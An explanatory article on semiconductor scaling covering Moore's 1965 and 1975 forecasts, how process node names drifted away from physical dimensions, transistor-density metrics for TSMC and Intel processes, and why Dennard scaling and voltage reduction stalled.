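# Semiconductor scaling from 10 micrometres to 5 nanometres, and whether Moore's law can continue

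## What does Moore's law say?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years while the price of the chip stays roughly level. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, with the number doubling every year. He revised the doubling period to two years in 1975. People have since also used the name for growth in computer speed, the falling price of computing and other exponential trends.

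Chipmakers introduce new manufacturing methods in generations called process nodes, each named after a length. The leading node was 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) in 1971 and 5 nanometres (five millionths of a millimetre) in 2020. Over that period, transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, rose several hundred thousandfold. A node's name used to give its feature size, the smallest line or gap the process could print reliably. Recent names match no physical dimension, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes them as marketing terms that still sound like distances.

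### How a chip works and how factories make one

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current can flow through a short strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode called the gate sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator, and the gate's voltage determines whether the channel conducts. Gate length is the distance the current travels under the gate.

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) circuits, which pair two opposite kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type conducts when its gate voltage is low. In the simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, one input wire feeds both gates. The p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, and the n-type connects it to ground. A high input turns the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output drops to ground; a low input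 does the reverse. The inverter therefore turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and larger groups of these pairs perform the other logic operations. While the input is steady, one transistor in the pair is off, so very little current flows, and the circuit draws significant power only when it switches. The n-type-only circuits that most computers used in the 1970s drew current even when idle, and CMOS replaced them in the 1980s.

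Factories build these circuits in layers, repeating a cycle that Li (2023) describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide from the lithography-machine maker ASML. The process starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, today usually 300 mm across. The factory deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light through a patterned plate and shrinks the pattern onto the resist. Developing washes away the exposed resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Where the design requires it, the factory also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Then it strips the remaining resist and starts the next layer. A finished chip has dozens of layers, with transistors at the bottom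 and metal wiring above, and takes thousands of steps to make. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, the individual chips. One wafer may hold a few dozen large dies or thousands of small ones.

A lithography machine prints all the features in its field of view together, however many there are. The cost of processing a wafer therefore depends mostly on its area and the number of steps, and hardly at all on how many transistors it carries, which is the economic basis of Moore's law. Transistor density depends on pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, such as gate to gate or wire to wire. Pitch includes the gap as well as the line, so gate length alone is a poor guide to density. If every pitch shrinks to 70% of its old value, each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, and density roughly doubles.

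Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls as dies grow, because a bigger die is more likely to have a defect. In the early 1960s, low yield looked like a serious objection to integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled the critics' reasoning that single transistors had yields of 10 to 20%, so a circuit of eight would work 0.2⁸ of the time, or less than three times in a million.

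### The 1965 article

*Electronics* magazine asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the components industry. At the time, the military was the main buyer of integrated circuits, and a chip cost more than the same circuit wired up from separate parts. Moore wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics. To support this argument, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) plots manufacturing cost per component against the number of components on a chip. Components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors.

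The cost per component follows a U-shaped curve as components are added to a circuit. Adding components to a very simple circuit lowers the cost of each one almost in proportion, since the same piece of silicon and the same package now carry more. Past a certain point, yield drops fast enough to cancel the gain, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the bottom of the curve at about 50 components in 1965. In a 1995 lecture, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he put it at about ten for 1962.

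A toy calculation, not from Moore's article, shows why the bottom of the cost curve moves. Suppose every chip the factory attempts costs the same amount k, and each component brings an average of d fatal defects, scattered at random. A chip with N components then works with probability e^(−dN), where e is about 2.718, and each component on a working chip costs k × e^(dN) / N. That cost is lowest at N = 1/d, where it equals e × k × d. So if cleaner processing or smaller components halve d, the cheapest design holds twice as many components and each costs half as much. Moore's forecast for 1970 has roughly this form, with a minimum at about 1,000 components, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost. Yields were already improving, and Moore reported that by 1965 those of ordinary integrated circuits were about the same as those of single devices.

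The famous straight line is in a second graph, where Moore plotted the complexity of Fairchild's products by year. He reasoned that the most complex chip on sale would never be far past the cheapest point, because costs rose so steeply beyond it. The plot runs from a single transistor in 1959 to a device of about 60 components that Fairchild was about to introduce. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the article, counts five points. They lay close to a line representing a doubling every year, which Moore extended to 1975 and about 65,000 components.

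Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, objected that Moore's numbers don't add up, because 50 components doubling every year for ten years makes 51,200. But Moore's line starts from one component in 1959, and sixteen doublings from there give 65,536. The objection has more force for 1970, where the line gives 2,048 but Moore's text gives 1,000, a figure he took from the cost curves. The newsletter's other complaint, that the popular version of the law counts only transistors and leaves out cost, is fairer, because Moore was forecasting the number of components on the chip that made each component cheapest.

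### The 1975 revision

The forecast held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade, where Moore had predicted ten. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), a conference paper, Moore asked where the growth had come from. An annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 amounts to a factor of about 65,000, and he split it into three parts:

- Larger dies contributed a factor of about 20. Manufacturers had reduced the density of defects, so they could make bigger chips at an acceptable yield.
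- Finer dimensions contributed about 32. Line widths had gone from roughly 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Moore's measure was the average of line width and spacing, which is half the pitch.
- "Circuit and device cleverness" accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. Most of this was the removal of wasted space, such as the structures that isolated one component from the next.

Multiplied together, 20 × 32 × 100 gives 64,000. In doublings, that is 4.3 + 5 + 6.6, or about 16.

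Cleverness had been the biggest contributor, but there was little room for more. The most complex chip of 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which packed its storage cells side by side with no contacts between them. Moore expected tighter packing to yield at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over the sixteen years, or one about every 21 months. Moore rounded cleverness's share of past progress to half, and so arrived at a doubling every two years.

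Moore expected the slowdown to take until the end of the decade, because Intel had larger CCD memories on the way. But alpha particles from the packaging material wiped out stored bits, so those memories never reached the market and growth slowed at once. In 1995, he found that chips since 1975 had followed the unrounded calculation from die size and finer dimensions more closely than the two-year rule. Physics Today's *More on Moore's Law* gives a matching figure for memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every 3.4 years, or doubled every 20 months.

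### Where the 18 months came from

"I never said 18 months," Moore told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 *Scientific American* interview. He told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from Dave House, an Intel manager. House was talking about performance. If a chip's transistor count doubles every two years and each transistor also switches faster, computing power should double sooner than the transistor count does. Doubling every 18 months means a factor of about 2.5 every two years, the product of 2 from the extra transistors and 1.26 from faster switching. According to Microprocessor Report, people arrived at 18 months by taking the midpoint of 12 and 24, but House's version explains why the figure is attached to computing power.

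Applied to transistor counts, the choice of doubling time matters enormously. Starting from 50 components in 1965, the newsletter calculated what each version implied for 2004:

| Doubling time | Transistors on an economical chip in 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 37 million |

Intel's largest processor that year, a version of the Itanium 2, had 592 million transistors. The 24-month figure is low partly because it assumes doubling every two years from 1965 to 1975, when the count was doubling almost every year. Starting instead from the 32,000 components of the 1975 CCD memory and doubling every two years gives about 740 million, which is fairly close to the actual count.

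### Four trends under one name

People who argue about whether Moore's law is alive are often talking about different quantities. There are four main ones.

| Trend | Measure | Why smaller transistors helped |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Transistors per square millimetre | Each transistor and its wiring take up less area |
| Cost per transistor | Dollars per transistor | More transistors share the cost of the same area |
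| Speed | Switching rate, or clock frequency | There is less charge to move, over a shorter distance |
| Energy per operation | Joules per operation | Each switch moves less charge at a lower voltage |

Moore plotted the number of components per chip, which is not quite the same as density because a chip can also gain components by getting bigger. Growth in die area alone accounted for more than four of the sixteen doublings from 1959 to 1975.

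For decades the four improved together. As Moore put it in 1995, "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." He had already noted in his 1965 article that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard of IBM turned this idea into an exact rule, Dennard scaling, in 1974. But the trends have different causes, so one can stop while others continue. Cost per transistor depends on the price of processing a wafer as well as on density, and speed and energy depend on how far the voltage can fall. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising, and cost per transistor levelled off around 2012, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

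Definitions of the law differ along the same lines. The Stanford review defines it as an exponential fall in the cost of making a transistor, while Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Someone using the Stanford definition could declare the law finished while someone counting transistors saw it continue, so each trend needs to be judged on its own record. A similar disagreement arose in 2004, when Intel retreated from higher clock frequencies and commentators announced the end of Moore's law. Microprocessor Report replied that the law had never been about clock frequency.

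### An observation that became a target

No principle of physics sets a doubling time of two years. Moore did not use the word "law" in 1965; according to Microprocessor Report (2005), Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the term. Moore had drawn a line through a few points, and companies later began to plan around it. He told Gibbs that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so.

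Chip makers are under pressure to keep pace because silicon is expensive. Moore estimated that finished chips had sold for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. A company one generation behind gets fewer transistors out of the same area, and its products are slower. Knowing the pace also helped newcomers. Moore thought Japanese firms became formidable rivals once they saw that memory chip capacity quadrupled each generation, which let them aim for the next step.

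The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, made the target explicit in shared roadmaps, which set out the line widths the industry should reach and when. Such a schedule is valuable because no chipmaker can move to a new node alone. The lithography machines, resists and patterned plates all have to be ready at about the same time, and other companies make most of them. The roadmap's goal was a new generation every three years, but publishing it led companies to try to get slightly ahead of one another, and they moved to a new generation every two years.

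How much credit the law deserves is disputed. Mollick's (2006) history of how it became established found the praise for it "curiously out of place" beside its performance, given that Moore had to change the rate after ten years. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee progress at the expected rate. In 1975 Moore expected several more years of annual doubling, and the failure of one kind of memory chip was enough to prevent it, though the industry had no formal roadmap then.

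Staying on a smooth curve can also take growing effort, which the curve doesn't show. Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, up from $1.9 billion the year before. When the company started in 1968, a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years, for machines that would process larger wafers but no more of them per hour. By then he thought money would control the rate of progress.

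## How did chips get from 10 micrometres to 5 nanometres?

Between 1971 and 2020, chipmakers went through about twenty generations of manufacturing, most of them named for a length roughly 0.7 times that of the previous generation. The table lists ten of these generations, each with a mass-market processor as its representative chip. The density column gives the chip's transistor count divided by its die area.

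| Node | First volume production | Representative chip | Transistors | Die area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 1971 | Intel 4004 (1971) | 2,300 | 12 | 190 | Silicon gates replace aluminium; a whole processor fits on one chip |
| 3 µm | 1977 | Intel 8086 (1978) | 29,000 | 33 | 880 | Faster n-type transistors replace p-type |
| 1 µm | 1984 | Intel 486 (1989) | 1.2 million | 173 | 6,900 | CMOS replaces n-type-only circuits |
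| 350 nm | 1993 | AMD K6 (1997) | 8.8 million | 162 | 54,000 | Oxide-filled trenches separate transistors; five layers of wiring |
| 130 nm | 2001 | Intel Pentium 4 "Northwood" (2002) | 55 million | 146 | 380,000 | Copper wiring replaces aluminium at Intel |
| 90 nm | 2003 | Intel Pentium 4 "Prescott" (2004) | 125 million | 112 | 1.1 million | Strained silicon |
| 45 nm | 2007 | Intel Core 2 Duo "Wolfdale" (2008) | 410 million | 107 | 3.8 million | High-k gate insulators and metal gates |
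| 22 nm | 2011 | Intel Core i7 "Ivy Bridge" (2012) | 1.4 billion | 160 | 8.8 million | FinFETs |
| 7 nm | 2018 | Apple A12 (2018) | 6.9 billion | 83 | 83 million | More multi-patterning, then EUV on a few layers from 2019 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Apple A14 (2020) | 11.8 billion | 88 | 134 million | EUV on most of the critical layers |

In the last column, strained silicon is crystal stretched or squeezed so that charge moves through it faster. High-k materials insulate the gate with less leakage, and a FinFET is a transistor whose channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Intel (2021) says it led the industry to all three. Multi-patterning means printing one layer in several steps, and EUV is lithography with extreme ultraviolet light.

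The production dates from 1 µm onwards follow the timeline in *Technology Node*, an entry in the online chip reference WikiChip, except that Intel began 22 nm production a year before WikiChip's date. Memory makers often reached a node first. The Japanese telephone company NTT had a 1 µm memory chip in 1984, five years before the 486 came out.

According to WikiChip's dates, the time between chip generations fell from three years to two in 1999 and stayed there until 2009. *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), the engineering society IEEE's successor to the older industry roadmaps, attributes the faster pace to consumers, who had started buying personal computers and expected better ones sooner.

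### The 0.7× rule

Shrinking every pitch to 0.7 of its old value halves the area and so doubles density. The two most important are gate pitch and the metal pitch of the densest wiring layer. The wires run across the gates, so gate pitch limits how closely circuits can pack in one direction and metal pitch limits it in the other. Shrinking only one of them to 0.7 increases density by a factor of about 1.4.

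The familiar names come from repeatedly multiplying by 0.7 and rounding. Starting at 130 nm, this gives 91, 64, 45, 31, 22, 15, 11, 7.5 and 5.2. The industry's names were 90, 65, 45, 32, 22, 14, 10, 7 and 5.

Foundries, which manufacture chips that other firms design, often followed a full node with a "half node" about 18 months later, shrinking every dimension to 0.9 times its previous length. The 40 nm node followed 45 nm in this way, and 28 nm followed 32 nm. A half node increased density by only about 23%, but it was cheap to adopt. The foundry had written the full node's design rules with the second shrink in mind, so customers could move an existing design across with modest adjustments.

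### When the name stopped measuring anything

From the 1970s through most of the 1990s, a node's name was a real measurement of both gate length and metal half-pitch, which were about the same. The name was useful because the half-pitch gave an idea of how densely the process could pack a chip, and the gate length of how fast the transistors would switch.

Gate length then stopped matching the node name. The last figure below is a projection, and the others come from WikiChip and *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore.

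| Node | Gate length | Gate length as a multiple of the name |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 500 nm | 1.0 |
| 250 nm | 200 nm | 0.8 |
| 180 nm | 130 nm | 0.7 |
| 130 nm | 70 nm | 0.5 |
| 45 nm | 25 nm | 0.6 |
| 22 nm | 26 nm | 1.2 |
| 5 nm | about 18 nm | 3.6 |

In the late 1990s, processor makers were competing on clock speed, and a shorter gate switches faster. According to IEEE, they cut the gate to about 60% of its previous length with each generation, instead of the usual 70%. This made transistors faster without increasing their density. A 130 nm process therefore had gates as short as those expected one or two nodes later.

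This couldn't go on, because very short gates leak current even when the transistor is off. Gate length stalled at around 25 nm with the 45 nm node and increased after the 32 nm node. Density kept rising because chipmakers were shrinking the space around the gates, and the numbers in the node names kept falling. By the time Intel switched to FinFETs at the 22 nm node, the gates were longer than 22 nm and the metal half-pitch was 40 nm, nearly twice the node's nominal size.

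Accounts therefore differ on when node names stopped matching gate lengths. Intel puts the break at 1997 and others put it around 2011, and both dates are defensible. In 1997 gates became shorter than the names indicated. Around 2011 they became longer, so the names began to overstate how small the transistors were.

According to IEEE, a few companies began averaging half-pitch and gate length to get a more impressive number, some then used gate length alone, and eventually each new name was just 70% of the previous one. Intel's names fit the 70% rule better than they fit gate length. They went from 180 to 130 to 90 nanometres while its gates were already far shorter than any of those, so the names indicated a chip's generation rather than its gate length.

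### The dimensions of a 5 nm process

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, began mass production on its 5 nm process in April 2020, according to WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process*. TSMC's conference paper on the process gave no transistor dimensions. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter Angstronomics, reports a gate pitch of 51 nm and a tightest metal pitch of 28 nm, based on electron-microscope images of the Apple A15, a later phone chip.

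Gate length is less certain. The 2021 edition of the IEEE roadmap projected 18 nm for the industry's 5 nm node, but this was not a measurement of TSMC's chips. An article on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, puts TSMC's channel length as low as 6 nm.

The larger figure, 18 nm, is more believable. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains that gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the width of one metal contact and two insulating spacers. At a 51 nm pitch, an 18 nm gate leaves 33 nm for the contact and spacers, while a 6 nm gate leaves 45 nm, and a company trying to save space would be unlikely to leave that much. *More Moore* (2020), the logic and memory chapter of IEEE's roadmap, also projected that gate length would stop shrinking at about 12 nm, even in the 2030s, because the gate loses control of a shorter channel.

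Under the old half-pitch definition, TSMC's 5 nm process would be a 14 nm node. IEEE's figure was 18 nm because its roadmap assumed a metal pitch of 36 nm for the 5 nm generation, and TSMC's wires turned out to be closer together than that. By either figure, the name makes the process's features sound much closer to atomic size than they are.

### Measuring density directly

Since process names no longer measured a length, several engineers proposed describing a process by how many transistors it fits into a square millimetre. That number depends on which transistors are counted.

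Mark Bohr, then a senior Intel engineer, argued in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess* that dividing a chip's transistor count by its area is a poor way to compare processes. He pointed out that the result depends heavily on the design, for example on how much cache memory the chip has. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the layout of the circuits. On TSMC's 5 nm process, that product is 51 nm × 28 nm, or about 1,400 nm², while the average transistor in a logic circuit takes up about 7,300 nm².

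The difference arises because designers don't place transistors one at a time. They build logic from standard cells, ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows like books on a shelf. All the cells in a row have the same height, and their widths are whole numbers of gate pitches. Bohr's proposal, which revived an older industry formula, was to take two common cells and average their densities:

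density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop cell ÷ its area)

A two-input NAND gate is about the simplest useful logic circuit and has four transistors. A scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing, is much bigger. The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design.

The formula is easy to work through for TSMC's 5 nm process, using Angstronomics' measured cell height of 210 nm and its standard assumptions about cell widths:

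- The NAND cell is three gate pitches wide, so its area is 3 × 51 × 210 = 32,130 nm². Four transistors in that area make 124.5 million per mm².
- The flip-flop has 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches, or 203,490 nm², which makes 157.3 million per mm².
- The weighted average is 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3 = 137.6 million per mm².

This was well below expectations. TSMC had said that the process was up to 1.84 times as dense as its 7 nm process, and WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* (2019) had estimated 171.3 million transistors per mm² from second-hand reports of its pitches. By Bohr's formula, it was actually 1.52 times as dense. TSMC's number came from laying out a complete Arm processor core in both processes. That is a more realistic test in some ways, but designers can trade area for speed, so TSMC had some freedom in choosing which versions of the core to compare. Angstronomics favoured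 the formula because it matched finished chips such as Apple's A14, which averages 134 million transistors per mm².

The step from 7 to 5 nm also shows how far chipmaking had moved from the 0.7× rule. The metal pitch shrank by that factor, from 40 to 28 nm, but the gate pitch fell only from 57 to 51 nm and the cell height only from 240 to 210 nm. Cells shrank less than the metal pitch partly because TSMC ran five signal wires through each cell instead of four. The smaller gate pitch and cell height increased density by a factor of 1.28, and reducing the empty space between neighbouring cells contributed a further factor of 1.19.

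### Why Intel's 10 nm matched TSMC's 7 nm

That empty space also accounts for the difference between TSMC's 7 nm process and Intel's 10 nm process. By Bohr's formula, TSMC's is slightly less dense, although the names suggest that it is a generation ahead and about twice as dense.

| | Intel 10 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 54 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 272 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitches lost between neighbouring cells | 1 | 2 |
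| Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | 100.3 | 90.6 |

TSMC's cells are shorter, and a section one gate pitch wide takes up about 7% less area than Intel's. But TSMC's 7 nm process used two dummy gates to isolate neighbouring cells electrically, while Intel used the width of one. The extra width matters most in small cells, and TSMC's NAND cell is four gate pitches wide while Intel's is three. With Intel's spacing, the same formula would give TSMC about 108 million transistors per mm² and put it ahead, so the ranking depended on a layout technique that node names and pitches don't reveal.

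In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr complained that some companies had kept advancing their node names with little or no gain in density. He had a commercial reason to object, since Intel's larger numbers made its processes look worse than they were. The comparison above supports his claim, although Intel's 10 nm process reached volume production years late.

In July 2021 Intel adopted the naming convention it had resisted. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Process Roadmap Through 2025* reported that Intel renamed the next version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" to line up with the names TSMC and Samsung were using. The planned 7 nm process became "Intel 4". Intel advertised 10 to 15% more performance per watt for Intel 7 but no reduction in area, so the number in the name dropped by a full node without the transistors getting any closer together.

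Processes with the same nanometre number also differ in density. WikiChip lists Samsung's first 5 nm process at 126.9 million transistors per mm² and TSMC's at 138.2 million, which is close to Angstronomics' figure. Samsung's process was a modest revision of its 7 nm process and about 1.3 times as dense.

Even a single process has more than one transistor density. TSMC's 5 nm customers can choose taller cells with three fins per transistor instead of two, which carry more current and switch faster. Angstronomics calculates that these cells fit 92.3 million transistors per mm², a third fewer than the dense cells and barely more than TSMC's dense 7 nm cells. A node's headline density is that of its densest cells, and a chip that needs speed may not use many of them.

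### Other replacements for the node name

Paolo Gargini, who chairs the IEEE roadmap, suggested going back to physical lengths. His GMT metric gives the gate pitch (G), the metal pitch (M) and the number of transistor tiers (T). The roadmap's 5 nm generation is G48M36T1, and TSMC's actual process would be G51M28T1. Gargini included T because he expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029, after which chipmakers would have to stack transistors in layers. GMT ignores cell design but is still a decent guide to density. From TSMC's 7 nm process to its 5 nm process, the product of the two pitches implies a 1.6-fold increase in density, compared with 1.52-fold by Bohr's formula.

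A group that included the three Berkeley engineers behind the FinFET proposed a broader measure, the LMC metric. It reports the density of logic transistors, main-memory cells and the connections between the two, because, they argued, a computer's performance depends on all three. They worried that node names shrinking towards zero made the field look finished and were putting off good students, so they wanted a number that would rise with progress and have no natural end.

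The first figure is a problem because the group deliberately left open how to measure logic density, and the published examples vary widely as a result. Samuel Moore, in *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, reported a state-of-the-art system as 38 million logic transistors per mm². His longer article on nodes gave 260 million. Density also varies within one process. SRAM, the fast memory on a processor's own die, is a regular grid of six-transistor cells. At 0.021 square micrometres per cell, TSMC's 5 nm process fits 286 million SRAM transistors into a square millimetre, about twice the density of its logic. Bohr wanted companies to report SRAM separately for this reason.

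Not everyone thought the industry needed a new number. Michael Mayberry, Intel's chief technology officer, liked the idea of a system-wide metric but doubted that one number could describe a process, since customers also care about performance, power and cost. Arm, which designs processor cores, had given up on a single figure and was measuring blocks of complete processor designs. A vice president at GlobalFoundries, a foundry that had abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, noted that only three companies were still making the most advanced nodes, so the question barely affected the rest of the industry. The industry kept the old names, and in 2025 Intel was still explaining to customers that node names had once matched physical lengths but no longer did.

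### From the 4004 to the A14

If we take the process names literally, going from 10,000 nm to 5 nm shrinks each side of a transistor by a factor of 2,000, which should increase transistor density by a factor of 2,000², or 4,000,000.

Transistor density rose less than the process names imply. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors on 12 mm², or 192 per mm². The A14 has 11.8 billion on 88 mm², or 134 million per mm², which is about 700,000 times as dense. That is 19.4 doublings in 49 years, or one every 2.5 years, while the names imply one every 2.2 years. Shrinking each side of a transistor by a factor of about 840 would give the same 700,000-fold gain. It would take a 10 µm process to 12 nm, not far from the 14 nm that TSMC's metal half-pitch suggests.

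This calculation uses whole-chip densities, which Bohr warned against. The two Pentium 4 chips in the table at the start of the section show the problem. Density tripled between them, though the move from 130 to 90 nm should only have doubled it. Prescott had twice as much level-2 cache as Northwood, and cache packs tightly.

Over 49 years, though, errors of that size barely affect the doubling time. For the A14, the whole-chip figure is within 3% of the result from Bohr's formula. For the 4004, sources give a transistor count of either 2,250 or 2,300, a negligible difference. Even a 20% error in one of the die areas would shift the doubling time by less than two weeks. Starting from the 8086 in 1978 gives a doubling every 2.4 years.

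The 4004 used only p-type transistors, so a two-input logic gate needed three transistors, whereas in CMOS it needs four. Counting gates instead of transistors would therefore lower the gain to roughly 525,000 and raise the doubling time to 2.6 years.

Marketing can't explain the whole gap between 4,000,000 and 700,000, which amounts to about 2.5 missing doublings. Half of that shortfall arose between the 4004 and the 8086, when names still matched gate lengths. The names implied an 11-fold gain over that period, but the chips show less than a 5-fold one. From 3 µm to 130 nm, the chips' gains matched those implied by the names fairly well, and the rest of the shortfall came after 130 nm.

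Components per chip, Gordon Moore's own measure, grew faster than density. Samuel Moore estimated that the number of transistors on a single chip had increased about 15-million-fold since 1971, which works out to one doubling every 2.1 years. The largest chips of 2020 were far bigger than the 4004, and the extra area made up for the shortfall in density.

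## Why did shrinking transistors stop making chips run faster?

A processor's circuits take one step with each pulse of its clock, an electrical signal that pulses at a steady rate. The Intel 4004 of 1971 ran at up to 740,000 pulses a second. By late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz (GHz). Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising, although transistor density kept growing for years. Smaller transistors could still switch faster, but using that speed would have made chips too hot. Lower voltages had previously limited the heat, but by 2005 the voltage could hardly fall any further.

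### The 1974 scaling rule

In 1974, Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor while keeping it working properly. They divided the voltages and every dimension by the same number, κ (kappa), including vertical dimensions such as the thickness of the insulator under the gate. They also multiplied the concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that control how silicon conducts, by κ. The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their paper.

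The electric field inside a transistor is voltage divided by distance. Since both fall by κ, the field stays the same, and electrons cross the channel at the same speed as before. The rest follows from that:

- **Current** falls by κ. Each micrometre of channel width carries as much current as before, and the channel is κ times narrower.
- **Capacitance**, the charge a component stores per volt, also falls by κ. It depends on area divided by insulator thickness, and area falls by κ² while thickness falls by κ.
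- **Delay** falls by κ. A circuit switches once the current has moved enough charge, and the charge is capacitance times voltage. The charge falls by κ² and the current by κ, so the job takes 1/κ of the time.
- **Power per transistor** is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- **Density** rises by κ².

Under Dennard scaling, transistor dimensions and voltage shrink together, so the power each transistor uses falls by the same factor that density rises. A square millimetre of chip therefore gives off the same heat even as it holds more transistors.

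The usual 0.7× shrink corresponds to κ = 1.4.

| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per mm² | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 1 |

So a chip of the same size had twice as many transistors, and each could switch 1.4 times as often. Together they could switch about 2.8 times as much per second using the same power.

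The IBM group tested the rule with κ = 5. They made large transistors with insulators 100 nm thick and small ones with insulators 20 nm thick and channels about 1 micrometre long, then measured the current at a range of voltages. Once they allowed for the factor of five, the current-voltage curves for the two sizes nearly matched. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon of the small transistors.

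Two things did not scale, and Dennard and colleagues pointed out both. The first was the time a signal takes to travel along a wire. A wire's cross-section shrinks by κ² and its length by κ, so its resistance rises by κ while its capacitance falls by κ. The delay therefore stays the same while the transistors at either end get faster. Dennard and colleagues considered this a minor problem for the circuits of 1974. The second was how sharply a transistor turns off, which eventually stopped the voltage from falling.

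### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. The current it then carries depends roughly on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.4, that margin is 0.8 volts. Dividing both voltages by 1.4, as Dennard's rule requires, leaves a margin of 0.57 volts. Dividing only the supply leaves 0.46, and the transistor is about a fifth slower than it would be under the rule. If only the supply is divided by 1.4 again, the transistor is about half as fast as it would be under the rule. The threshold therefore has to come down along with the supply.

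Below the threshold, though, the current doesn't drop to zero. A switched-off transistor has an energy barrier between its two ends. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. The number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, raising the barrier by 26 millivolts (mV) divides the current by e, or about 2.7, so cutting it tenfold takes 26 × ln 10, or about 60 mV.

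At room temperature, a transistor needs at least 60 mV of gate voltage to change its current tenfold. This limit comes from temperature rather than from silicon, so it also applies to transistors made of carbon nanotubes or graphene if they work by raising and lowering a barrier. Ordinary transistors need more, because only part of the gate voltage acts on the barrier. The National Research Council gives 1.3 as a typical multiplier, which raises the requirement to 78 mV, and a hot chip needs still more. The council's rule of thumb is 100 mV for each tenfold change, which is about right for silicon near 100 °C.

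When threshold voltages were around 800 mV, leakage was too small to matter. Dividing the threshold by 1.4 in each of four generations would bring it down to 208 mV. Since leakage current grows tenfold for every 100 mV drop in threshold, that would multiply it by nearly a million.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1 micrometre node to roughly 10% at 100 nm. It also calculates that the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, would waste 520 watts if each leaked 10 billionths of an amp. That is most of the power the chip can draw, so its actual average leakage must be considerably lower.

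Cooling would help, because the 60 mV figure is proportional to absolute temperature. Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by κ as well, but found that electrons would then move more easily, which would upset the rest of the scaling. With κ = 1.4, chips would also have to run at about −59 °C after one generation and −120 °C after two. Engineers have occasionally tried refrigerated computers, but the gains usually don't justify the refrigeration.

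Current also leaked through the gate insulator. Dennard's rule made the insulator thinner with each shrink, and according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) it reached a practical limit of several atoms. At that thickness electrons can tunnel through, a quantum effect that lets them cross a barrier they don't have the energy to climb. High-k insulators later reduced this leak, but the 60 mV limit remained.

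Designers deliberately accepted some of the increase in leakage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that a lower threshold voltage lets a chip reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage, which saves switching energy but adds leakage. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. However, *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003), an ACM Queue magazine article for computing professionals, reported that leakage was already approaching half of total power, and that beyond that point lowering the supply voltage would make no sense.

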